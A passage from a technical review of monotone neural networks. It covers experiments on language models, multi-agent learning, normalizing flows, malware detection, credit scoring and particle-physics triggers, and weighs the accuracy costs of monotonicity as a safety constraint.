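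Oskin attributes the original deficit to how the units use their parameters. The two products always add up to A, so a unit supplies one independent feature and one combination, whereas two GELU neurons would supply two independent features. Independent features seem to help more on ordinary text. All the language-model results come from single training runs.

A second experiment measured what the units can compute without attention. Oskin trained stacks of feed-forward sublayers to determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The table gives the length of the longest string that each type of stack could handle, averaged over five runs.

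| Type of unit | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| A × B only | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A × B and A × (1 − B) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Explicit negation added at most one bit. But this doesn't measure the value of negation, because units without the second product, A × (1 − B), could still negate. A and B are sigmoids of weighted sums whose weights can have either sign, and reversing all the signs, including the bias's, turns B into 1 − B. To isolate negation, an experimenter could require non-negative weights throughout the stack. A × B would then be monotone, and A × (1 − B) would be the only source of reversal. Adding or removing the second product would show how much reversal helps.

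Oskin's results also suggest why language modeling is a poor test for lost logic. During training on ordinary text, most units beyond the first layer stopped making real use of B. In training on the odd-or-even task, by contrast, the share of units that combined two inputs jumped from 0.6 to 47.5 percent when the network solved the task. Next-word prediction apparently benefits little from such logic, so a restricted model could lack it and still have a good perplexity.

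The same study found that logic units made the model harder to train. With logic units in half of each sublayer, the model finished its first epoch with a perplexity of 21.6, compared with 19.0 for the standard model. With three quarters, training broke down after about 136,000 steps, and with only logic units, it broke down after about 16,000. Oskin suspects that the cause is sigmoids in their flat regions, though this is unconfirmed. GELU neurons seem to keep training stable by providing a path on which gradients don't vanish. In a monotone sublayer made entirely of sigmoids, the only such path would be the residual connection.

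### Tests that would expose a lost ability

A better test would require reversals and give no credit for rules that work only most of the time. It should compare the monotone model with an ordinary one and with the free-signs and no-feed-forward controls. Unrestricted attention can in principle produce the reversals, so if the monotone model failed, the most likely reason would be that the restriction makes them harder to learn. Longer training would show whether the monotone model catches up.

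A test of negation should supply the facts in the text, since T5-small stores few. The text can be "The door is locked" or "The door is not locked", and the question can be "Is it true that the door is locked?" or "Is it true that the door is not locked?" The answer is "yes" if both or neither contain "not". This is XOR with the answers reversed, and a monotone rule can get three of the four combinations right, so a score of 75 percent would not show that the model handles negation. The result to report is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations.

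A more natural test would use inference. "She bought a dog" implies "She bought an animal", but "She didn't buy a dog" does not imply "She didn't buy an animal", because negation reverses the direction of the inference. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues note in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* that even the strongest models of the time had trouble being consistent in both directions. A test with equal numbers of examples in each direction would catch a model that always accepts the more general word.

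Nesting exceptions in a rule raises the number of reversals gradually. For example, in the rule "Entry is free, except on Saturdays, unless you are a member, except during festivals," the answer changes from yes to no, back to yes, and to no again as the conditions come to apply one after another. Each "except" adds one fall in Markov's sense. A rule with one "except" needs one NOT gate, a rule with two or three needs two gates, and a rule with four to seven needs three. If the monotone model fails at a lower level of nesting than the free-signs control, the restriction has made reversals harder to learn.

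Oskin's odd-or-even (parity) task is suitable with two changes. First, the accuracy needed to count a string length as solved should rise from 75 percent to close to 100 percent. OR agrees with XOR on three of four inputs, so a monotone network would pass at two bits under Oskin's threshold. Second, the weights that feed the bits into the network must be non-negative, because negative weights would supply the bits' complements. Without attention, a monotone network should then fail at two bits, which would confirm that the restriction works as intended. Adding attention layers one at a time would show how much of the ability to compute parity each layer restores.

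**Matching.** The model receives a table of 0s and 1s showing which workers can do which jobs, and decides whether every worker can have a different job. Random tables make a poor test because nearly every large one has a solution. The lower-bound proofs use two kinds of table, but those with a solution have far fewer 1s than those without, so an unrestricted model could succeed just by counting 1s. Giving every table the same number of 1s would remove this shortcut, but it would also make the task easier for monotone circuits, as happens with slice functions.

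A fair test set would therefore include sparse and dense tables, with and without solutions, in proportions that prevent the model from using the count to guess whether a table has a solution. The theorems imply nothing about tables small enough for T5-small, so a single score would mean little. Training the monotone model and the free-signs control on tables of increasing size would be more informative, because it would show whether the gap between their scores widens.

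## Experiments outside language

Researchers have tested monotone networks for longer outside language than in it. Networks seem to lose little from the restriction on tasks where the right answer is monotone, though few experiments measure the loss directly. On other tasks, the restriction can make a model choose the wrong action.

### Small datasets with monotone inputs

Designers of monotone networks usually compare them on the same few public datasets. In COMPAS, a model predicts from 13 features whether a person with a criminal record will reoffend within two years. In a loan dataset of half a million records, a model predicts the risk of default from 28 features, and the predicted risk should rise with past bankruptcies and fall with income. In a third dataset, a model predicts heart disease from 13 features.

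Only four features in COMPAS, five in the loan data and two in the heart data have an agreed direction of effect. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, fix the signs of the first-layer weights on those features and let the weights on the others take either sign. All later weights are non-negative. In principle, this doesn't limit how the network can use the unconstrained features, because the first layer can pass on both a person's age and its negative, which gives the later layers the complements they need.

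The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for this design and three others, one from Sartor and colleagues, one from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), and one from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). The first row is for a plain network with non-negative weights and sigmoids, which Sartor and colleagues trained for comparison.

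| Design | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6 | 65.5 | 90 |

None of the four papers reports results for an unrestricted neural network on these datasets. Some list XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, but Sartor and colleagues count it among the methods that guarantee monotonicity. The table therefore shows that the monotone designs perform about equally well, but not how much accuracy they lose by being monotone.

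Even the ranking is doubtful. If a fifth of the 6,172 COMPAS records are for testing, the best design classifies only about five more people correctly than the worst. Runje and Shankaranarayana ran each model ten times and averaged the best five results, which makes their design look better. They also report 67.3 percent accuracy on COMPAS for a network with non-negative weights, two points below the similar network in the first row, so training details can matter more than the choice of design.

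These tasks also need very little computation. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3 percent on COMPAS with a network of 37 parameters, and 65.3 percent on the loan data with 69 parameters. An exponential gap in size would not show up in a task that such a small network can handle.

### Four ways to keep a network monotone

Runje and Shankaranarayana take the absolute value of each restricted weight, with a minus sign for features that should lower the output. With ReLU alone, such a network could represent only convex functions, so they give some neurons ReLU, some its reflection, and some a bounded activation made by joining pieces of the two. The engineer has to choose how many neurons get each kind. Their proof that the network can approximate every monotone function requires the bounded activation, but they found that networks train better when most neurons use the other two.

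Sartor and colleagues avoid this choice by using the sign of each weight to determine its activation. A positive weight w contributes w·σ(x), and a negative one contributes w·σ(−x). Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight makes the contribution rise. For example, with ReLU and a weight of −2, the contribution rises from −6 at x = −3 to −2 at x = −1.

One experiment measured the average gradient in three kinds of untrained networks. A tiny gradient barely changes the weights during training, and a huge one makes training unstable.

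| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Activation chosen by sign | 0.010 | 1.26 |

The ReLU gradients explode from layer to layer because signals cannot cancel when the weights are non-negative. Choosing the activation by sign reduces both problems, but the gradients still grow more than a hundredfold.

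The design of Nolte and colleagues allows weights of both signs throughout. It limits how steeply an ordinary network g can rise or fall in any input, then adds a straight line steep enough to cancel the worst fall:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the monotone inputs)

If the slope of g always lies between −λ and λ, the slope of f in each monotone input lies between 0 and 2λ. To enforce the limit, the network scales down any column of weights whose absolute values have too large a sum. Because g can subtract, the exponential lower bounds for networks with non-negative weights do not apply to f, although limiting the slopes may itself require a larger network.

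That limit causes the trouble in training, because the model cannot fit a function steeper than 2λ. ReLU makes this worse by blocking part of the signal, which leaves the network flatter than the limit allows. With λ = 1, a ReLU network of this kind cannot represent the absolute value of x. Nolte and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts small groups of values, which loses no steepness. They note that the usual weight initialization methods do not suit this design.

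Krasnov and colleagues start from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which replaces the single weight on each connection of an ordinary network with a learned curve. A list of coefficients determines each curve, and the curve always rises if each coefficient is larger than the last. Training adjusts the first coefficient freely. Each later coefficient is the previous one plus e^ω, where ω is also adjusted in training. Starting from 0.2, the values ω = −1 and ω = 0 give the coefficients 0.2, 0.57 and 1.57. The exponentials can make training unstable when ω is very large, which they controlled by pulling the parameters toward zero, though they warn that deeper networks may need more than this.

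### Comparisons with unrestricted networks

A few experiments include a model without the constraint. *Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling* (2024) trained sets of small networks on COMPAS and found that those trained without a monotonicity condition were less accurate and less monotone. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues likewise report that training toward monotonicity can improve a model. This is plausible for small, noisy datasets, where an unrestricted network can mistake noise for a real dip.

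Krasnov and colleagues report a far larger benefit, but it is weak evidence about the effect of monotonicity. They trained networks to learn random polynomials with positive coefficients. With six inputs, the monotone network had a mean squared error of 0.05 and the unrestricted one had an error of 16,063. The polynomials have values between 0 and 1, so a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. The unrestricted network had evidently failed, and a version with ordinary safeguards against overfitting would have been a fairer comparison.

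When the data are clean, an unrestricted network can have the advantage. Sartor and colleagues trained several networks to reproduce x + cos x, which never decreases. The unrestricted network learned fastest, their own design was nearly as fast when its layers were wider, and the sigmoid network with non-negative weights was slower. All three can represent the function, so the differences come from training.

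*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) suggests that much of this disadvantage comes from how a design enforces monotonicity. In its experiments, a network with free weights was trained to satisfy the constraint with the help of an auxiliary network. In all ten runs, the trained network met the constraint at every point checked, and on average it fitted the data better than a network of the kind Sartor and colleagues propose. The better fit came with less certainty, because checking many points does not guarantee that the constraint holds everywhere.

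In particle physics, researchers have used the restriction to contradict the training data on purpose. The LHCb experiment at CERN must filter particle collisions in real time. Particles that travel unusually far before decaying are often of interest, but detector faults produce similar outliers, and the training data label many of these outliers as background. An unrestricted network therefore learned to reject particles that had traveled very far. Nolte and colleagues required the network's score to rise with distance, and their network kept long-lived particles at a nearly constant rate. Over all lifetimes, it kept a few percent fewer of the wanted particles than the unrestricted network did. The physicists accepted this loss because no simulation can include the unknown particles they hope to find.

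### Monotone features for tasks that are not monotone

Krasnov and colleagues also tested monotone networks on data with no natural direction, such as images of handwritten digits. Brightening pixels can turn a 1 into a 7 or a 3 into an 8, and the ten digits can't be ranked so that a brighter image always means a higher-ranked digit. Their network only had to compress each image into a short list of features. A separate classifier then used those features to find the ten most similar images and identified the digit from them.

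They prove that a monotone network needs at most twice as many features as an unrestricted one to keep the same groups of examples apart. Any smooth feature can be written as the difference of two increasing functions, so the monotone network can output those two functions separately, for example replacing x₁ − x₂ with the features x₁ and x₂. The idea resembles Valiant's trick for arithmetic circuits. The theorem bounds the number of features but not the size of the network that computes them. It also does not guarantee equal accuracy, because the groups may be stretched in the new feature space and the classifier uses ordinary distance.

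In practice, monotone networks needed fewer extra features than the limit. On the digits and on a dataset of dried beans, an unrestricted network was more accurate than a monotone network with the same number of features but less accurate than one with twice as many. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the monotone network was more accurate even with the same number of features. The classifier was unrestricted in all these experiments, so the results support the idea that an unrestricted component can make up for a monotone one.

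Another experiment used two monotone networks, one to compress an image of a bright spot into three numbers and the other to redraw the image from them. Every pixel gets brighter when the spot becomes wider, taller or more intense, so drawing the image from these properties is a monotone task. The three numbers followed the spot's true width, height and intensity much better in the monotone model (a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for its unrestricted counterpart), but its images were less accurate, with an error of 12.1 compared with 5.8.

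One likely reason is that estimating the spot's width from such an image is not monotone, even though drawing the image is. If the center of the spot gets brighter and the pixels around it stay the same, the spot must be narrower. The estimated width should therefore fall, but a monotone network's output cannot fall when an input rises.

### QMIX and the payoffs it cannot represent

Monotonicity is a riskier assumption when several agents have to coordinate. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) trained teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit sees only its surroundings and has a network that assigns a value to each of its possible actions. During training, a mixing network with non-negative weights combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of how well the team will do.

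The constraint makes the team's best joint action much easier to find. If the team's value never falls when a unit's value rises, the team does best when each unit picks its own highest-valued action. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the team only has to compare 50 values. The units can also choose without communicating.

An unrestricted network reads the overall state of the battle and generates the weights of the mixing network, with an absolute value to keep them non-negative. The team's value can therefore depend on the state in any way. It still cannot represent a situation in which one unit's best action depends on what another unit does at the same moment. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, use this payoff table for two agents as an example:

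| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does better with A than with B (8 instead of −12). In a monotone mixture, this requires agent 1's value for A to be higher than its value for B. But if agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B (0 instead of −12), which requires the opposite. Agent 1 has only one value for each action, so no monotone mixture fits the table. The smallest table with this problem has two agents with two actions each, and gives a reward of 1 when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. This is XOR with the outputs reversed.

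QMIX must therefore approximate this table, and Rashid and colleagues argue that the approximation with the lowest squared error can favor the wrong actions. Their claim is right, but this table does not demonstrate it. Their best fit changes the 8 to −12 and leaves everything else correct, so its squared error is 20² = 400. A monotone table with 8 for the pair (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has a squared error of only 8 × 6² = 288, and it favors the right actions.

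If the best payoff is lowered from 8 to 6, the best-fitting monotone table no longer makes (A, A) the single best choice. Any monotone table that does so has an error of at least 288. A table with −8.4 throughout the first row and column and 0 elsewhere has an error of 259, and it makes both agents avoid A. More computing power or exploration would not help, because this table fits the complete payoff table better than any monotone table that makes (A, A) the single best choice.

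Training can fail even when the best fit would succeed. Training weights the error on each pair of actions roughly by how often the agents try that pair, and agents that have come to prefer B or C rarely both try A. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained QMIX on the same table with 12 in place of 8 in *Beyond Monotonicity*. QMIX learned a value of −12 for the best pair and chose actions worth 0.

Weighted QMIX changes how much each error counts. Suppose the best payoff is 6 and errors on all other pairs count one tenth as much. The error of the table that picks the right actions drops from 288 to 29, while the error of the table that picks the wrong ones drops only from 259 to 213. The best pair is not known in advance, so one version gives full weight to any pair that the monotone network undervalues. A second, unrestricted network learns the true values, so the monotone one only has to propose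 actions. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a suitable weight always leads to the right choice. In their experiments, the method solved a predator-and-prey task that QMIX could not, and it did better than QMIX on a range of StarCraft maps.

### Whether the loss matters in standard tasks

A year later, *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) challenged the practical importance of these failures. Earlier comparisons had used different training settings for different algorithms. The new study tuned each algorithm and repeated the tests on hard StarCraft maps and a second cooperative environment. QMIX came first, and results worsened as the constraint loosened, with Weighted QMIX third of four. The extra freedom apparently made learning harder in these tasks and gave the teams little they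 needed.

Hu, Cui and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026 after removing the constraint from QMIX. Their version beat the original on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, in some cases learning much faster, and it also recovered the payoff table with the 12. They argue that the guarantee is unnecessary if agents mostly take the actions with the highest current value estimates. An unrestricted mixing network can settle on values that lead the agents to a poor joint action, but their analysis of one-step games shows that such solutions are unstable, so further training tends to move away from them.

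Hu and colleagues' StarCraft and football results do not isolate the effect of the constraint, however, because the new method also calculates its training targets differently and rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. They mention that more exploration helped their version and not the original, but a fair test would give both versions the same targets and rewards.

The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of monotonicity depends on the rest of the training method. The constraint steers learning toward values that the agents can act on when exploration is ordinary, but with better exploration the agents find those values without it, and the functions it excludes begin to matter. Either way, a good score on StarCraft is no evidence that QMIX can handle a task where agents must match each other's simultaneous choices.

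### Why normalizing flows lose nothing

Monotone parts do not limit what a normalizing flow can represent. A flow is a model of a probability distribution. Papamakarios (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, describes it as an invertible transformation between a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and the complicated distribution of the data. An autoregressive flow transforms one coordinate at a time, and each transformation can depend on the earlier coordinates.

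*Neural Autoregressive Flows* (Huang, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a small monotone network to transform each coordinate. A second network, the conditioner, whose weights can have any sign, takes the earlier coordinates as input and sets the monotone network's parameters. Huang and colleagues prove that such a flow can approximate any continuous probability distribution.

*Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) explains that this is because the required transformation is monotone by definition. For each coordinate, it is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the coordinate is at most x, given the earlier coordinates. That probability cannot fall as x rises. Applying the transformation to every coordinate in turn spreads the data evenly over a cube, and the inverse turns evenly spread points back into data.

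Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between x₁² and x₁² + 1. The data fill a curved band. The transformation of x₂ is

u₂ = x₂ − x₁²

For a fixed x₁, u₂ rises with x₂, so a monotone network can compute it. As x₁ goes from −1 to 1, u₂ first rises and then falls, but the monotone network doesn't have to produce this pattern because the conditioner computes −x₁² and supplies it as a bias.

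Monotonicity is useful here because a strictly rising function has exactly one inverse, and its slope gives the probability density that the model needs. A small practical drawback is that the monotone network usually has no formula for its inverse, so the model has to search for the x that produces a given output. Each step of a simple search halves the remaining interval, so twenty steps narrow it by a factor of about a million.

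### How far the comparison with attention goes

Flows and transformers with monotone feed-forward sublayers both have an unrestricted part that supplies context for a monotone part. A flow's conditioner sets all the parameters of the monotone network, whereas a transformer's feed-forward weights are the same for every text, and attention can only change the vectors that enter the sublayer. But anything an attention head adds to a vector shifts the weighted sums of the hidden neurons, as a bias would, so attention could supply the −x₁² in the example if an earlier layer had computed it.

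More importantly, the unrestricted parts of the two models receive different inputs. In the flow, the conditioner for x₂ receives only x₁, so the output rises with x₂ whatever the conditioner does. If the conditioner also received x₂, it could supply a bias of −2x₂ and turn x₂ into −x₂. In a transformer, attention heads read the same features that the feed-forward sublayers process. To get the flow's guarantee, a designer would have to withhold the monotone input from the attention heads, as with the reserved safety signal described earlier.

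The theorem about flows is also weaker than it sounds, because a flow only has to produce the right distribution, and many different functions do that. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so is 1 − u, so a flow that needs to generate such numbers can always use the increasing function, u. A language model can't make this substitution when the correct answer changes from yes to no once a condition applies.

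## Monotone models in use

Microsoft, the credit bureau Equifax and the LHCb experiment at CERN have built monotone models for practical use. Microsoft wanted malware detectors that attackers cannot fool with harmless padding, Equifax wanted credit scores that lenders can explain, and LHCb wanted to avoid throwing away particles nobody has seen before. The constraint made malware detectors considerably less accurate, but it caused little or no loss of accuracy in credit models and the LHCb trigger. Only Microsoft is known to run unconstrained models alongside the monotone ones.

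### Malware detectors that ignore signs of innocence

A malware author can often get past a detector by adding harmless content. A Windows program can carry extra bytes that never run, and if the detector has learned to associate some bytes with clean software, adding enough of them will outweigh the malicious part. In a monotone detector, added content can raise the suspicion score but never lower it.

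Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the idea on two malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes. One was a convolutional network called MalConv, and the other was a logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum based on which six-byte sequences a file contains. They trained each on two million files, with and without restricting its weights to be non-negative. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used decision trees and features such as the libraries a program loads and the files it opens.

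| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms | Evasion by adding content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, ordinary | 97.2% | about 9% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 88.8% | about 9% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences, ordinary | 98.7% | about 8% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 88.5% | about 8% | 0% |
| Decision trees, ordinary | 74.6% | 0.9% | not measured |
| Decision trees, monotone | 61.9% | 1.0% | ruled out by design |

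The false-alarm rates in the first four rows are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming about half of the test files were malicious. These rates barely change, so nearly all the lost accuracy comes from missed malware. MalConv's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 89.4 percent, but the share of malware it missed rose from 2.8 to 11.2 percent. Fleshman and colleagues find this acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block clean programs.

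Making spam filters monotone reduced their accuracy more, from 96.5 to 82.6 percent on one collection of emails and from 99.7 to 93.6 percent on another. But the ordinary filters missed every spam message once the attacker added seven well-chosen words in the first case, or four in the second.

The 13-point drop that Incer and colleagues report combines the effects of monotonicity and of removing features. They first discarded features that an attacker can easily change in either direction, such as the network addresses a program contacts. That left about 100,000 of 200,000 features, and they trained only the monotone classifier on the smaller set. Training an unconstrained classifier on the same set would have separated the two effects.

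### Where the guarantee leaked

The 0.6 percent that evaded the non-negative MalConv did so because of how it handles short files, though in theory none should have evaded it. MalConv pads each file to a fixed length with a special value, and it had learned to score this padding as slightly suspicious, probably because the malware in the training data tended to be shorter. Adding content replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

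Fleshman and colleagues proposed a simple fix, making the padding carry no information, but the problem seems to have a more basic cause. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content, and traces the weakness to the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each byte. Byte values are labels rather than amounts, so replacing one with another can lower some of those numbers, whatever the signs of the weights. Language models look up their tokens in the same way.

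Another difficulty arises when a model chooses among many classes, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. Such models usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. As with the logits described earlier, raising the score for "potato" makes "cat" less likely. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a feature shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any negative weights in the last layer can be removed this way, so requiring non-negative weights there doesn't restrict the model.

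For images, Fleshman and colleagues therefore replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and restricted only the final layers. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of four datasets. The protection was weak. It made highly confident errors harder to provoke, but Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat it.

### Running a monotone detector beside an ordinary one

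Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by combining a monotone classifier with an ordinary one and flagging a file if either flagged it. Since their false alarms add up, each classifier had to be stricter than before about which files it flagged. The monotone classifier caught 56 percent of malware and the ordinary one caught 69 percent. Together they caught 73 percent, with a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent. Adding content to a file can defeat the ordinary classifier but not the monotone one, so an attacker who can only add content cannot push detection below 56 percent.

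Microsoft followed this work and put its first monotone models into Defender, its antivirus product, in late 2018. It reported in 2019 that they detected less malware overall than the ordinary models, so it ran both and combined the results. By then it had three monotone classifiers, one of which blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This figure shows that the model was useful, but Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates in the text.

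The either-or rule preserves the monotone classifier's guarantee. A trained combination preserves it only if low scores from the other classifiers can't override a high score from the monotone one, and Microsoft doesn't explain how its combination handles this.

Microsoft also treats digital signatures, which identify a program's publisher, differently. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers can't get malware signed by a trusted company, so their classifier could treat a trusted signature as evidence that a program was harmless. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain certificates, and its monotone models ignore signatures. Proving that a model is monotone doesn't show which assumption is right. The 2019 account also doesn't show whether Defender still uses these models.

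### Credit scores that come with reasons

Lenders in the United States must tell people why they were refused credit. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (McBurnett, 2019), an Equifax paper, quotes the relevant rules. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors that lowered a consumer's score, at most four, in order of importance. The Federal Reserve's commentary on Regulation B, a rule against discrimination in lending, says that it "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis." The law therefore requires reasons but not a monotone model. Equifax's own conclusion is that the reasons should be logical and should help the consumer improve the score.

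A common way to find the reasons is to calculate how many points the applicant would gain if each input alone were set to its best possible value. In the loan network from the first section, Ann has an income of 40 and three years in her job, and she scores 5. Suppose the highest possible values are 100 for income and 10 for years. An income of 100 would raise her score to 145, and ten years in the job would raise it to 40. Income is therefore her first reason, with a gain of 140 points, and time in the job is her second, with a gain of 35.

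Changing h₁ + 2h₂ to h₁ − 2h₂ makes the network non-monotone. Ann's score would then rise from 5 to 25 if her income were 60, but fall to −15 if it were 100. The method uses only the value at the end of the range, 100, so it would wrongly show that her low income had not lowered her score. In a monotone network, the best value is always at that end. The order of the reasons can still be debatable, because the points lost on one input may depend on the others.

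Equifax announced its monotone network, NeuroDecision, in a 2018 press release. Miller (2020) writes in *Explainable AI in practice* that training eliminates negative paths, which are paths from an input to the score that contain an odd number of negative weights. This is slightly looser than banning negative weights, since a path may still contain an even number of them.

Lenders could instead keep an unconstrained network and use a simpler model to explain it. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021) tested a related shortcut, using a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs to explain a NeuroDecision model. The reasons or their order differed between the two models for 95 percent of consumers. Equifax therefore requires the reasons to come from the model that produces the score, which makes it hard to add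 an unconstrained model as Microsoft did.

### What the credit constraint costs

McBurnett and colleagues claim that unconstrained networks did worse than NeuroDecision in every test Equifax had run on data from after the training period. They argue that unconstrained networks fit noise that doesn't last. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a trial that Equifax completed in 2022 gives it only weak support. The trial used three years of loan records from Sabadell, a Spanish bank, under the supervision of Spain's central bank. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) lists how much each model improved on logistic regression when tested on later data:

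| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost), unconstrained | 3.5% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), monotone | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 1.9% |

The two neural networks performed almost equally well. For decision trees, the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain, and the best model overall was unconstrained. But Equifax found that unconstrained models sometimes gave people a better score for spending more days in default, which a lender would struggle to justify.

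Independently of Equifax, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured how much the constraint lowers the AUC of decision-tree models on five public datasets. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. On the two largest datasets, the constraint typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2 percent. The average drop across datasets was 0.6 to 0.9 percent, depending on the software.

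A model can rank borrowers well and still estimate their risk inaccurately. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) compares two XGBoost models, one of them monotone, on data from the lending platform Lending Club, one of the large datasets in the benchmark. The monotone model's risk estimates were closer to the average, and it lowered them more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid. AUC may not reflect such a change, because it depends only on the order of the estimates, but the change would affect a bank that uses the estimates to set interest rates.

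Equifax still has an undated page about NeuroDecision on its website, but it is unclear how many lenders use the technology. The 2018 announcement calls it "regulatory-compliant" and says that regulators had reviewed it. Equifax's *summer of ai* describes many meetings with US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but neither a review nor a meeting amounts to official approval. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, published conclusions on the Sabadell trial in 2022, according to its *El sandbox español y otros instrumentos para promover la innovación financiera* (2023). In the passage Equifax quotes, the central bank says monotone models can give lenders an alternative to logistic regression with comparable explanations.

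### The LHCb trigger

Protons collide in the LHCb detector about 30 million times a second. Software called the trigger keeps the data from about 100,000 of these collisions per second and permanently discards the rest, so an unknown particle that the trigger rejects is lost. LHCb's physicists wanted a network that would not reject particles for traveling unusually far, even though the training data pushed it toward rejecting them.

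They call their design a monotone Lipschitz network, after the mathematical term for its limit on the network's slope. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) point out that rejecting the farthest-traveling candidates keeps the largest number of wanted particles overall in the training data, so a network under the constraint must keep fewer of them. Nolte and colleagues found that the constraint lost a few percent of the wanted particles.

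*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks for a later stage of the trigger, which looks for particles containing a beauty quark. One must be monotone in 4 of its 9 inputs and the other in 7 of 17. On a simulated decay that was not in its training data, the smaller network kept more of the far-traveling particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. It still lost some of the farthest-traveling particles, because their values for the inputs without a monotonicity constraint can look like background.

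The unconstrained network in this test also had no slope limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monotonicity. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, set the slope limit low so that ordinary measurement errors can't change the score much.

These networks replaced the decision trees used in earlier years and, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), perform better. *Feebly Interacting Particles* (2025) reports that the trigger recorded about as much data in 2024 as in the experiment's first two runs combined.

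LHCb has kept the design but loosened the constraint. According to *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b trigger* (2026), the score had to increase with some inputs throughout Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022, but with others only until 2024. The paper also tests training penalties meant to make the network's decisions depend less on a particle's lifetime. These penalties could partly replace the monotonicity constraint, though that may not be why LHCb loosened it.

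LHCb has also applied the slope limit to networks that identify electrons and muons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (2026) reports that these networks run stably in the trigger. Their success is evidence that the slope limit works, but not necessarily that monotonicity does.

### What the successful cases hide

Most of these accounts were written by organizations that adopted monotone models. A company that tried one and dropped it has little reason to publish the result, and an antivirus company might not want attackers to know it had done so. LHCb mentions its partial move away from monotonicity in the caption to a list of input features. The published losses are therefore probably smaller than those a typical organization would see, and these accounts can't show how often organizations give up on monotone models.

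These organizations also knew which way each restricted input should push the output. More missed payments should never improve a credit score, and physicists could decide that a longer flight makes a particle more interesting. Where no direction was clear, they could leave the input unconstrained or drop it. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* also measured a loss in AUC of between 2.5 and 21.2 percent when the direction was wrong, for example when a model had to treat a higher income as a sign of greater risk. Designers of monotone language models face this risk with every direction they choose inside the network, where they have no comparable knowledge to guide them.

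## Measured costs of other architectural limits adopted for safety

The capability tax of a safety constraint is the performance, compute or engineering effort that developers give up to meet it. Results from a single monotone T5-small cannot show how this tax changes as models grow. Other architectural limits provide better evidence because researchers have tested them on larger language models, sometimes at several sizes.

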